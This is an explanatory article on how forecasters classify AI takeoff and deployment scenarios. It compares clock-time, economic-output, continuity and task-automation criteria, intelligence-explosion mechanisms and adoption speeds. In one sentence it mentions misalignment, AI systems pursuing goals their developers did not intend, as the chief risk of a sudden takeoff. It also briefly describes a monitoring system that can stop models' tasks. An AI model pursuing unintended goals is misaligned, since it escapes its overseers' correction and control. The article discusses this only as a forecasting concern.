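# How forecasters classify AI takeoff and deployment scenarios and represent sudden jumps

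## What are scenario sets, takeoff and deployment?

A scenario is a description of one possible future. Planners usually write several together, and a scenario set is the group that one study presents as covering the futures that matter. Sets about artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly feature two processes, takeoff and deployment. Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability, or somewhat below it, to AI far above it. Deployment is the use of an AI capability, either inside the organisation that developed it or in the wider economy. Planners classify scenarios by how these and other processes unfold. Jumps, which are sudden changes in level, are hard to fit into this classification because they can occur in almost any class.

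### Scenarios and forecasts

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, borrowed the word "scenario" from Hollywood. According to *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019), he reportedly liked it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting. Later writers complained that nobody agreed on its meaning. To test this, Spaniol and Rowland searched planning literature going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, kept the 77 that offered a real definition, and counted the words in them. The definitions had much in common. They describe a scenario as a story about future circumstances that its users mostly do not control. It should be possible and free of contradiction, and it belongs to a set whose members overlap little and differ in some way that matters. The agreement is partly due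 to the sample, which came mainly from Intuitive Logics, a school of scenario planning that judges scenarios by their plausibility. Other schools start from probable or preferred futures.

Climate researchers use the word "scenario" in much the same way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario as a plausible account of how things may develop, given consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

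A forecaster tries to name the likely outcome or estimate its probability, and the forecast can later be checked against events. A scenario can be useful even when it is unlikely, a contrast that OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, draws explicitly. Detail alone can make a scenario improbable. A story with ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, has about an 11 percent chance of coming true in full. Planners accept this because they want to know how a plan would fare if something like the story happened.

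Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, argues for using several AI scenarios because nobody can supply a single good forecast. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes an example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median estimate gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years later, even though the two events sound similar. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 instead of 2047.

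Forecasters who are not AI experts face a different problem. They normally start with a base rate drawn from a reference class, a group of similar past events, but many questions about advanced AI have no such class. Their record on AI questions so far is poor to middling. Convergence Analysis cites an analysis of a 2019 AI tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, in which the crowd only narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic studied a different set of AI questions and judged the forecasts more favorably, though they also thought such questions were harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine expert knowledge with forecasting skill in a tournament on existential risks, where domain experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, debated for months. Their estimates on AI did not converge.

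Planners who use scenarios still need probabilities, because a plan will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, and they have to judge which group is more likely. Convergence Analysis treats scenario planning as a complement to forecasting that helps to find the questions worth forecasting. Sarma and colleagues go a little further and propose using forecasts to structure the scenarios. They compare AI planning to defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. The comparison is only partly apt, because a crisis over Taiwan is a recognisable kind of event, while people who plan for advanced AI also have to describe the event they are preparing for.

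### Parameters, classes, variants and branch points

Convergence Analysis describes scenarios as combinations of parameters set to particular values, often with a narrative attached. A parameter is an uncertain feature of the world that can take several values, which planners use to tell scenarios apart. The simplest scenario sets vary only one parameter. For example, the economist Anton Korinek built three scenarios that differ in the time left until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The three are business as usual, AGI in about twenty years, and AGI in about five.

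When scenarios differ on two or more parameters, it helps to rank the parameters by importance. A class is a group of scenarios that share the values of the main parameters. A variant is a version of a class that differs from the others in something less important, such as a secondary parameter, an event or an ending. For example, a planner might make takeoff speed the main parameter, with a dividing line at one year, and who holds the strongest systems the secondary one. If the secondary parameter has two values, this gives two classes with two variants each.

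| | One developer holds the strongest systems | Many developers hold comparable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fast class: takeoff lasts less than a year | One company outruns its rivals, and governments learn of it late | Several companies go through the same few months side by side |
| Slow class: takeoff lasts a year or more | One company keeps its lead for a decade and sells access | Strong systems spread among firms and countries as they improve |

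A branch point is an event or decision after which one scenario divides into two or more. The two fast variants might be identical until thieves try to copy the leading company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. If the theft fails, the company remains alone in the lead, but if it succeeds, many others soon have comparable systems.

Analysts choose which parameter is the main one. A lawyer who works on competition policy might sort scenarios by ownership first and treat fast and slow takeoffs as variants within each class. Convergence Analysis states that no single set of parameters is correct and that the choice depends on the scope and methods of the work.

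Planners also have a reason to combine parameters instead of examining them one by one, because a preference about one can depend on another. For example, someone might prefer AGI to arrive in twenty years rather than five, other things being equal, but prefer the earlier date if making AI safe turned out to be easy, because the benefits would come sooner. Considering the date and the difficulty of safety separately would miss that preference. But combining parameters quickly produces too many scenarios. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations, far more than anyone can write up or read, so planners have to discard some and group others.

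### Takeoff, deployment and the three stages

Takeoff is easy to confuse with timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Takeoff is the period of improvement that begins roughly at that point. AGI could come soon and then improve slowly, or come late and improve very fast. Sarma and colleagues note that even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario with a very early date for AGI, may be compatible with a gradual takeoff. Some researchers measure the speed of a takeoff by the time between two levels of ability, and others by the growth of economic output.

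The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop. If AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, each generation helps build the next, and progress may accelerate. This kind of growth is called an intelligence explosion. It could happen largely inside a laboratory, before customers had access to any of the systems, so a description of takeoff leaves much about deployment unsettled.

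Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts of advanced AI often run together:

- Capability: a system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Deployment: widely used products or workflows include the ability, but broad effects on society have yet to appear.
- Societal transformation: AI begins to have measurable effects, at significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

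The second stage in the RAND scheme is narrower than deployment in the general sense. A company that uses its own unreleased model for research has deployed it in the general sense, but may still be at RAND's first stage. The difference matters because an intelligence explosion requires only internal use. It can also be hard to tell when a model has reached the first stage. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can show performance on narrow tasks, but the broad abilities that cause most concern may be difficult to verify in a laboratory.

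Separating the stages resolves some disagreements. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The stages also call for different responses. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to capability, because a dangerous ability can have consequences before it is widely used. They would tie labour and education policy to the economic effects, which leave more time to watch and adjust.

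It is still unclear how far apart the stages are. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American manufacturing, in which productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after initial adoption. They also cite OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The manufacturing figure measures how long transformation took to follow adoption, while the ChatGPT figure measures only the start of deployment, since people can sign up for a chatbot long before their employers reorganise any work around it.

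Both figures are second-hand, and they call for some care because of how RAND produced the study. Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting under human direction. The human authors found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to nonexistent papers in the drafts. They corrected the errors they found, and each coauthor independently checked every reference before publication. Readers who need the exact lag or number of users should still confirm it in the works the study cites, including Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" for electrification and a February 2023 Reuters story for ChatGPT.

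A fast takeoff does not imply fast economic change, because capability and deployment can move at different speeds. Capabilities might improve rapidly inside laboratories while businesses adopt them slowly, and outsiders would then see little of this progress until developers released something. Conversely, modest improvements could transform an economy if firms adopted them immediately.

### Jumps and the trouble with classes

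A jump, which many writers call a discontinuity, is a sudden change to a level well beyond the previous trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken on the past trend. This measure requires some judgement about how to extend that trend.

A rate change is a lasting change in the speed of progress. Suppose some measure of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year. In a jump, a new system adds 30 points overnight, equal to three years of progress, and the measure then continues to rise by 10 points a year. In a rate change, there is no sudden gain, but the measure starts rising by 20 points a year. After three years, both curves are 60 points above where they started, and a forecaster who looked only at the start and end of that period could not tell them apart. People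 living through the change could, because a jump would surprise them overnight, while a rate change would give them three years to notice the faster progress. After those three years, the rate-change curve moves ahead and stays there.

Speed and suddenness are therefore separate properties. A takeoff can be fast but smooth if progress follows a trend that was already steep, and a slow takeoff can include a jump. For example, a takeoff in the slow class of the table above that would have lasted ten years might include one month with two years' worth of progress, and it would still last about eight years.

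Sudden jumps are the central difficulty in classifying AI futures. Classes should exclude one another, as when takeoffs are divided into those that last less than a year and those that last longer, but a jump can occur in either class. If the planner adds a third class for futures with a jump, an eight-year takeoff that includes one belongs to two classes at once. If the planner leaves jumps out, the set omits an event that might upset any plan based on it. Treating the presence of a jump as another yes-or-no parameter keeps the classes separate but doubles the number of combinations, and the planner must still specify where the jump occurs. For example, a developer that released a strong system after holding it back for two years would cause a jump in deployment without a jump in capability.

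The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considered sudden jumps when it built a scenario set for policymakers. Its researchers listed 25 candidate parameters and kept nine as the core. One of the 25 was "discontinuous take-off", defined as a leading developer going from automating half of its AI research to artificial superintelligence in less than a month. The researchers left it out of the core because they judged that it mostly raises the chance of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend. The Centre's five finished scenarios, presented by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), still include a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. This is consistent with dropping the parameter, since a rapid takeoff need not be discontinuous, and the automation of AI research, which would drive it, is one of the nine core parameters. But none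 of the nine distinguishes a smooth rapid takeoff from one with a sudden jump.

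## What separates one kind of AI takeoff from another?

People who disagree about fast and slow takeoffs are often measuring different things. They may be looking at how long AI takes to get from one level of ability to another, how fast the economy grows, how far one project pulls ahead of its rivals, or how closely progress follows its earlier trend. The same takeoff can be slow on one measure and fast on another, so a planner who sorts scenarios by takeoff has to choose a measure first.

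### Clock time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the best-known classification in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He starts the clock when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence and stops it at strong superintelligence, a level far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. AI Impacts lists his three classes:

- Fast: minutes to days
- Moderate: months or years
- Slow: decades or centuries

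The ranges are meant to separate takeoffs that allow different responses, so it matters little that a takeoff of three weeks falls between two classes. Over decades, governments can react, and engineers can test each system before they build a stronger one. People can rely only on the precautions they took beforehand if the takeoff lasts a few hours.

Bostrom explains the duration with a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to that chapter of the book, reproduces:

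rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply constant effort and the difficulty stays the same, ability grows linearly. If the system does most of the improving, effort grows in proportion to ability, and growth becomes exponential. But if each gain makes the next one proportionally harder, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again. Much of the disagreement about how long a takeoff would last is therefore about how recalcitrance changes near and above human level.

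The main weakness of clock time is that the start and end of a takeoff are both hard to date. Computers beat the best human chess players decades ago and still fail at some things children can do, so there may be no single day when AI becomes "human-level". Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, calls both of Bostrom's endpoints slippery in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence.

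### One project or the whole economy

An older dispute is about whether one AI or many would take off. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated what he called "foom" with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve quickly, probably by redesigning itself, until the rest of the world could no longer control it. Hanson expected many projects to advance together, trading ideas and products, so none would pull ahead of everyone else.

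Writers often describe Hanson's position as slow takeoff, although he thought whole brain emulation (software copies of human brains) might lead the economy to double every few months. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on a wiki about AI safety, quotes him as saying that the dispute concerns the "relative rate of growth of one AI system" compared with the rest of the world. If every project improved a thousandfold in the same month, the takeoff would be extremely fast but still consistent with Hanson's view, because no project would have grown faster than the others.

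The wiki page also lists a position that fits neither side, attributed to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In this scenario, no project makes a sudden leap, but one still gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could impose its will on everyone else. This could happen if a project with a small lead kept improving faster than the others. According to the page, this situation is unlikely to last, since a project with that much power could probably soon open a large technical lead.

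### World output

As machine learning advanced much faster than brain emulation, Hanson's version of gradual change came to seem less relevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradualist side. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts also quotes a companion condition, an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. A takeoff that fails the test is fast, and if output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff in this sense.

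Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes 23 years, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still be faster than any past boom in the world economy. The four-year interval also has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise the four-year interval could include the one-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the economy. In a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that precursors will exist but denies that they will have a proportionate effect. He cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, which contained little that was new and still broke the trend in Go performance.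 He also argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10 percent of the impact on the world.

In his essay, Christiano argues that AI's usefulness should rise more steadily than that of chimpanzees and their descendants, because AI developers aim at usefulness. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so a small change could make their descendants vastly more useful without any earlier sign. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still added many abilities at once with few new genes, so a design that allows this must exist, and AI researchers might come across it.

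Human evolution supports Yudkowsky's view that a sudden leap is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is, because it is a single case and selection was not for the abilities that leapt. Christiano also thinks a sudden leap is possible, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Forecasters also disagree about whether to use economic output as a measure at all. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls it overrated. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend until the world abruptly ends, partly because regulation would keep even impressive AI from changing the economy much. If he is right, output would give no warning. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that even a gradual technical advance might fail Christiano's test, because AI could remain a small part of the economy until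 just before it became transformative.

A reply to that post tests the objection with arithmetic. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly, human output stays at 100 units, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1 unit and the total was about 101. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. That makes this takeoff slow by Christiano's test.

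If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is 50, and total output has risen by only half in the previous four years. The dividing line is therefore close to a tripling of AI output each year, provided that AI can substitute for people throughout the economy.

### Continuity with past trends

Using the measure of jumps described earlier, Katja Grace of AI Impacts calls a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as one would have predicted by extrapolating past progress, and discontinuous if it contains a large jump.

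A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Cotra and Piper describe in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* how a laboratory able to replace its human employees with AI could multiply its workforce by 100,000. If those AIs did AI research, they might develop vastly superhuman systems in less than a year.

Whether a takeoff counts as continuous depends partly on which past trend forecasters extend and which quantity they measure. A forecaster who extended the economic progress of the 1700s would have missed the industrial revolution, while someone who expected each era of growth to be faster than the last might have been less surprised. To show why the quantity matters, Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, imagine a language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, exactly as expected from its extra computing power. If the better model could plan a year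 ahead and run a company, while its predecessor could do little more than write news articles, progress would be discontinuous in economic usefulness despite being continuous in accuracy.

The wiki comparison uses "discontinuity" in a second sense, to mean that one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined. If five companies all made the same leap on the same day, that would be a discontinuity by Grace's criterion but not by the wiki's.

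### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured a period that ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson 2023) counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate 100 percent.

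"Readily" means that organisations would profit from the necessary changes to their work and could make those changes within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. The measure concerns what AI could do, so it does not change if firms choose not to use AI.

Davidson acknowledges in the full report for Open Philanthropy that the 20 percent mark is fairly arbitrary. At 5 percent, AI might have had only a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, while at 50 percent it might already be transforming the world. He concentrated on the period before human-level AI because he thought there was more disagreement about it, and he expected the move from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year.

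Davidson's calculation uses effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a system multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Twice as much computation, or algorithms twice as efficient, doubles effective compute. He estimates how much more of it 100-percent AI needs than 20-percent AI, and divides that gap by the speed at which developers increase effective compute. Both are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three cases:

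- Median: 3.5 orders of magnitude / 1.3 a year = about 3 years
- Aggressive: 1 order of magnitude / 2 a year = 0.5 years
- Conservative: 8 orders of magnitude / 0.5 a year = 16 years

Davidson based the median takeoff speed on the previous decade, when effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending contributed 0.5 orders of magnitude, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computation 0.1. For the takeoff, he lowered the contribution from spending to 0.3, because budgets and the supply of chips are limited. He doubled the contributions from algorithms and cheaper computation, to 0.8 and 0.2, because AI would help with the research.

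The size of the gap is harder to estimate. Two points favour a small gap. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a modest increase in scale can make a great difference, and it is hard to automate just a fifth of a job whose tasks depend on one another. But the gap could be large, because AI is much better at some tasks than others and might take over a fifth of all cognitive work long before it could do the rest. The conservative estimate of the gap is eight times the aggressive one, while the speed estimates differ only fourfold, so uncertainty about the gap accounts for more of the range.

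Davidson also built a more detailed economic model. Without help from AI, closing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year gave a takeoff of 8 years. When AI progressively automated research and other work, his best-guess inputs gave 5 years. He ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a fifth above 7.6. The model assumes that AI is deployed as soon as it is developed, and it includes no sudden jumps. Davidson gave even a continuous takeoff about a 15 percent chance of lasting less than a year.

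These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they rest on pre-2023 trends. Later work no longer tracks the same quantities. Cotra notes that the GATE model from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, tracks economic output, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the cognitive capabilities of AI systems.

Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. If AI took over all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, she would count how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year. On a fast view, physical technology hardly changes while AI improves its own software, and then makes centuries of progress within months or less. On a slow view, it accelerates over several years. Many sceptics expect it to go only modestly faster, or to need AI just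 to maintain its previous pace. Forecasters using this measure don't have to decide when a machine is superintelligent, but the measure leaves out dangerous abilities that need no new physical technology.

### What drives the acceleration

Takeoffs also differ in their mechanism. Martin and Eth call the feedback loop of AI improving AI an intelligence explosion only if progress becomes nearly vertical over a large range. They call the AI that could start it "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do.

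An explosion through software requires that improvements not become steeply harder, that there be no ceiling just above human ability, and that progress depend mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. In an explosion through hardware, AI researchers find ways to make more computing power, which runs more AI researchers, who find ways to make still more. Individual systems need not become any smarter. Martin and Eth add that hardware and software together might produce an explosion even if neither could alone.

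In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill use these loops to classify intelligence explosions. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also manufacture the chips.

A software explosion could begin on the chips a company already has. A full-stack explosion needs factories and equipment, so it would probably start more slowly and be easier for outsiders to see. Cotra's fast and slow views differ in much the same way. But Davidson's slides raise the possibility that a software explosion might stall if researchers ran short of computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an explosion would force the world to handle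 major problems far faster than its institutions were designed to. The visible early stages of a full-stack explosion might give those institutions a little more time.

Martin and Eth combined several of these criteria in a table of four outputs. The table summarises the public positions of Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hanson, as Martin and Eth understand them, and adds a sceptic's position.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
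|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump near human level, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth once the AI is mature | Ever-shorter doubling times, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever-shorter doubling times, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling every few years, or more slowly |
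| Many systems of comparable power | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on whether there would be an intelligence explosion, but with Hanson on jumps and on the spread of AI among many projects. A single scale from fast to slow would hide this. Hanson and the sceptic give the same three yes-or-no answers and differ only in the rate of growth, but an economy that doubles every month is very different from one that doubles every ten years. Hanson's "no" on the intelligence explosion is the least certain entry. It has a question mark in the wiki comparison because he accepted that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's.

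### One path under every criterion

The same takeoff can receive very different labels, as an invented example shows. At the start of year 1, AI can readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks. World output doubles over years 1 to 4 and again in year 5. At the start of year 5, AI reaches human level on all cognitive tasks, and there is enough computing power to automate them. AI becomes superintelligent eight months later. No project is ever more than a few weeks ahead of its rivals.

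| Criterion | What happens on the path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock time | Eight months from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Yudkowsky against Hanson | Rivals stay within weeks of each other | Hanson's side |
| Christiano's test | Output doubles in four years, then in one | Slow |
| Davidson's metric | Four years from 20 to 100 percent of tasks | Slightly longer than his median |
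| Grace's continuity | No record of progress before year 1 | Undecided |
| Forethought's feedback loops | No account of what AI improved | Undecided |

The path is slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Both labels can be right because Christiano looks at the economy and Bostrom looks at the machine. To apply Grace's criterion, a forecaster would need earlier data and a rule for extrapolating from them. If progress had been accelerating for years, a curve fitted to those data might have predicted the eight months. A forecaster who had fitted a straight line to the same data might see a jump equal to decades of progress.

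### The trouble with "slow"

Christiano's use of "slow" has annoyed even people who find his distinction useful. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that he means something closer to "smooth". A smooth takeoff may end sooner than a sharp one, because AI helps with AI research throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff developers make little serious use of it until near the end. Newcomers assume that a "slow" takeoff ends later, and the post warns that policymakers will hear the word and conclude that they have plenty of time. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard".

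Some readers defended the word "fast", which can describe how steep a rise is without saying when it starts. One wrote that flying from Los Angeles to New York on Friday is faster than setting out by car on Monday, even if the driver arrives first. That reader later agreed, however, that the word misleads people in a conversation about when AI will arrive.

Other readers objected to the replacements. "Smooth" can sound reassuring, as if ordinary people would have time to see what was happening and keep control. The word also leaves out the length of time between the first transformative AI and a generally superhuman one, which some thought was the most important quantity. Another suggestion was to talk about whether power ends up concentrated or distributed, because that is often why people care about takeoff speed.

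The most practical reply was to stop using opposites such as "slow" and "fast". One person's "slow" means more than ten years and another's means more than six months, so a speaker should name a start, an end and the expected time between them. This works well for duration, but continuity still needs its own term, because two three-year takeoffs can differ in whether progress is steady or comes in sudden jumps.

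Yudkowsky disputes the idea behind the complaint, that a smoother takeoff brings powerful AI sooner. In his discussion with Christiano, he says that a gradual takeoff brings large effects earlier only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. That date is not fixed, and he thinks it would be later in a gradual world. Definitions can't settle this disagreement, so forecasters should state a scenario's dates separately from its speed and shape.

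### Which criteria are independent

Continuity and duration are independent, and neither determines when takeoff starts. One reader of the complaint about the word "slow" supposed that training transformative AI took 3 × 10³³ operations and training superintelligence took 10³⁴. Scaling up today's methods might take many years to reach the first figure and only one more to reach the second, so takeoff would be smooth and short but start late.

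Bostrom's and Davidson's durations are also logically independent, because they cover different periods. On the invented path, the eight months could shrink to eight days without changing the four years before them. In practice the two durations would probably rise and fall together, since AI's contribution to AI research affects both.

Whether one project or many take off depends partly on whether progress jumps. Martin and Eth point out that an intelligence explosion could accelerate every project equally, so speed alone does not put one in front. If there is a jump, one project will presumably make it first and hold the lead at least for a while. But even continuous progress can leave only a few projects in the race if advanced AI is expensive enough to build.

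An intelligence explosion and a jump can each happen without the other, and Martin and Eth draw all four combinations. The type of explosion is more closely tied to duration, since a feedback loop that depends on factories will usually take longer to accelerate than one that runs on software.

The result of Christiano's test depends on the other criteria and on how quickly the economy adopts AI. Davidson estimated that AI at his 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, roughly a tenth of the total, so most of a doubling would have to come from stronger AI. If AI went from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in a single year and firms adopted it immediately, there would be little time for a four-year doubling first. If adoption took a decade, the same technical takeoff could count as slow under Christiano's test.

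## How do deployment scenarios differ from capability scenarios?

A capability scenario describes what the best AI systems can do at each date, while a deployment scenario describes who uses those systems, for what purposes and how widely. Most takeoff criteria, including Davidson's count of tasks that AI could readily automate, concern capability. A set of scenarios that varied only in capability would leave out much of what governments, firms and workers have to plan for.

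### The deployment parameters

Suppose that in January a company finishes training a system that can do all the work of a good software engineer. The following year could still go at least eight ways, depending on how many companies have such a system and what happens to it.

| | One company has such a system | Many companies have one |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The company uses it to build its next model, and outsiders hear only rumours | Several companies do the same, and none knows how far the others have got |
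| Restricted access | The company picks fifty customers and turns the rest away | A customer whom one company turns away can try the next |
| Gradual diffusion | Anyone can buy it, but most firms take years to reorganise their work around it | Competition lowers the price, but firms still take years to reorganise |
| Rapid adoption | Most software firms depend on the same supplier within months | Most software firms switch within months and can change suppliers |

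Capability follows the same path in every cell, yet a programmer looking for work would have a very different year in each.

Developers can use a model internally to varying degrees. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), before OpenAI widened the model's use inside its own programming tool, Codex, it tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. A scenario that specifies "internal use only" should therefore also specify how much of the developer's own work the system does.

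Developers can deploy the same capabilities at different levels by restricting who can use a model or which tasks it will do for them. Anthropic did both when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public could use Fable 5, which has strong safeguards that block many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defending computer systems.

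The number of holders affects the other parameters. A single company can keep a system to itself indefinitely, but if ten companies have comparable systems, the least cautious of them decides when customers first get one. If a company publishes its model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and the company can no longer withdraw it. Some combinations of parameters are less likely than others, so a planner can discard a few.

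### Why adoption might be slow

The best-known case for slow adoption is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the three with legal research. Creating a new language model is invention, building a better research tool with it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt that tool is diffusion. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions, with a little innovation, and diffusion is far from complete.

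Each stage has its own speed limits, and faster invention does not remove the later ones. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay of the same name, Narayanan emphasises a large gap between models and products. A model's test scores do not show whether a product built on it is useful, partly because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. Diffusion then begins with early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and continues with adaptation, as people find uses that the old technology did not allow.

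Sarma and colleagues list the obstacles that firms meet at this point, which training a better model does not remove by itself. Regulators have to approve some uses, and someone has to accept liability for mistakes. Organisations have to change how they work. Changes to the physical world need robots, factories and infrastructure. Workers who fear for their jobs may resist, and so may the wider public.

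In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it rather than when developers create it, so society has many opportunities to shape its effects. They think this would remain true even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system. For a planner who accepts this argument, the deployment parameters matter more than the speed of takeoff.

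A hospital can adopt a lot of AI without replacing the people whose work the AI was supposed to do. Prospect, a British magazine, recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016. People who expect slow adoption often cite radiology, but the Mayo Clinic's experience is poor evidence for their view because it adopted AI aggressively.

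### Why it might be fast

People who expect rapid adoption often imagine an AI system that works like a remote employee. Firms that buy today's AI tools must connect them to their software, write instructions for them and teach staff when to trust them. A system that worked like a remote employee would need much less of this. The firm could give it an account, access to the right documents and a manager, and it would learn the rest on the job. Firms already know how to take on employees, so they would not have to invent a new way of working before they could use it.

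Sarma and colleagues trace a version of this argument to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay their own deployment. Competition between firms and between countries would add to the pressure to use them. In Davidson's takeoff model, even partial automation of cognitive work also produces feedback that speeds up later adoption.

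This mechanism makes a sudden rise in deployment quite likely, even if capability rises smoothly. A firm might skip several generations of tools because they are too much trouble to install. If an AI remote employee then arrived and needed little installation, the firm would adopt several years of improvement at once. Many firms might do so in the same few months.

Those who expect slow adoption reply that quick sign-ups are a misleading measure of economic change. They can cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that could spread a technology through their whole economy over those that merely pioneered it. Those who expect fast adoption reply that, unlike AI, electricity and other slowly adopted technologies could not help with their own installation. They add that even technologies that transformed the economy took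 a long time to raise productivity, so the absence of gains today proves little.

Another objection is to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow transformation could still be unlike any before it. The objection to the label is fair, but it doesn't affect the forecast of slow adoption, so a planner choosing a value for the speed of diffusion can set it aside.

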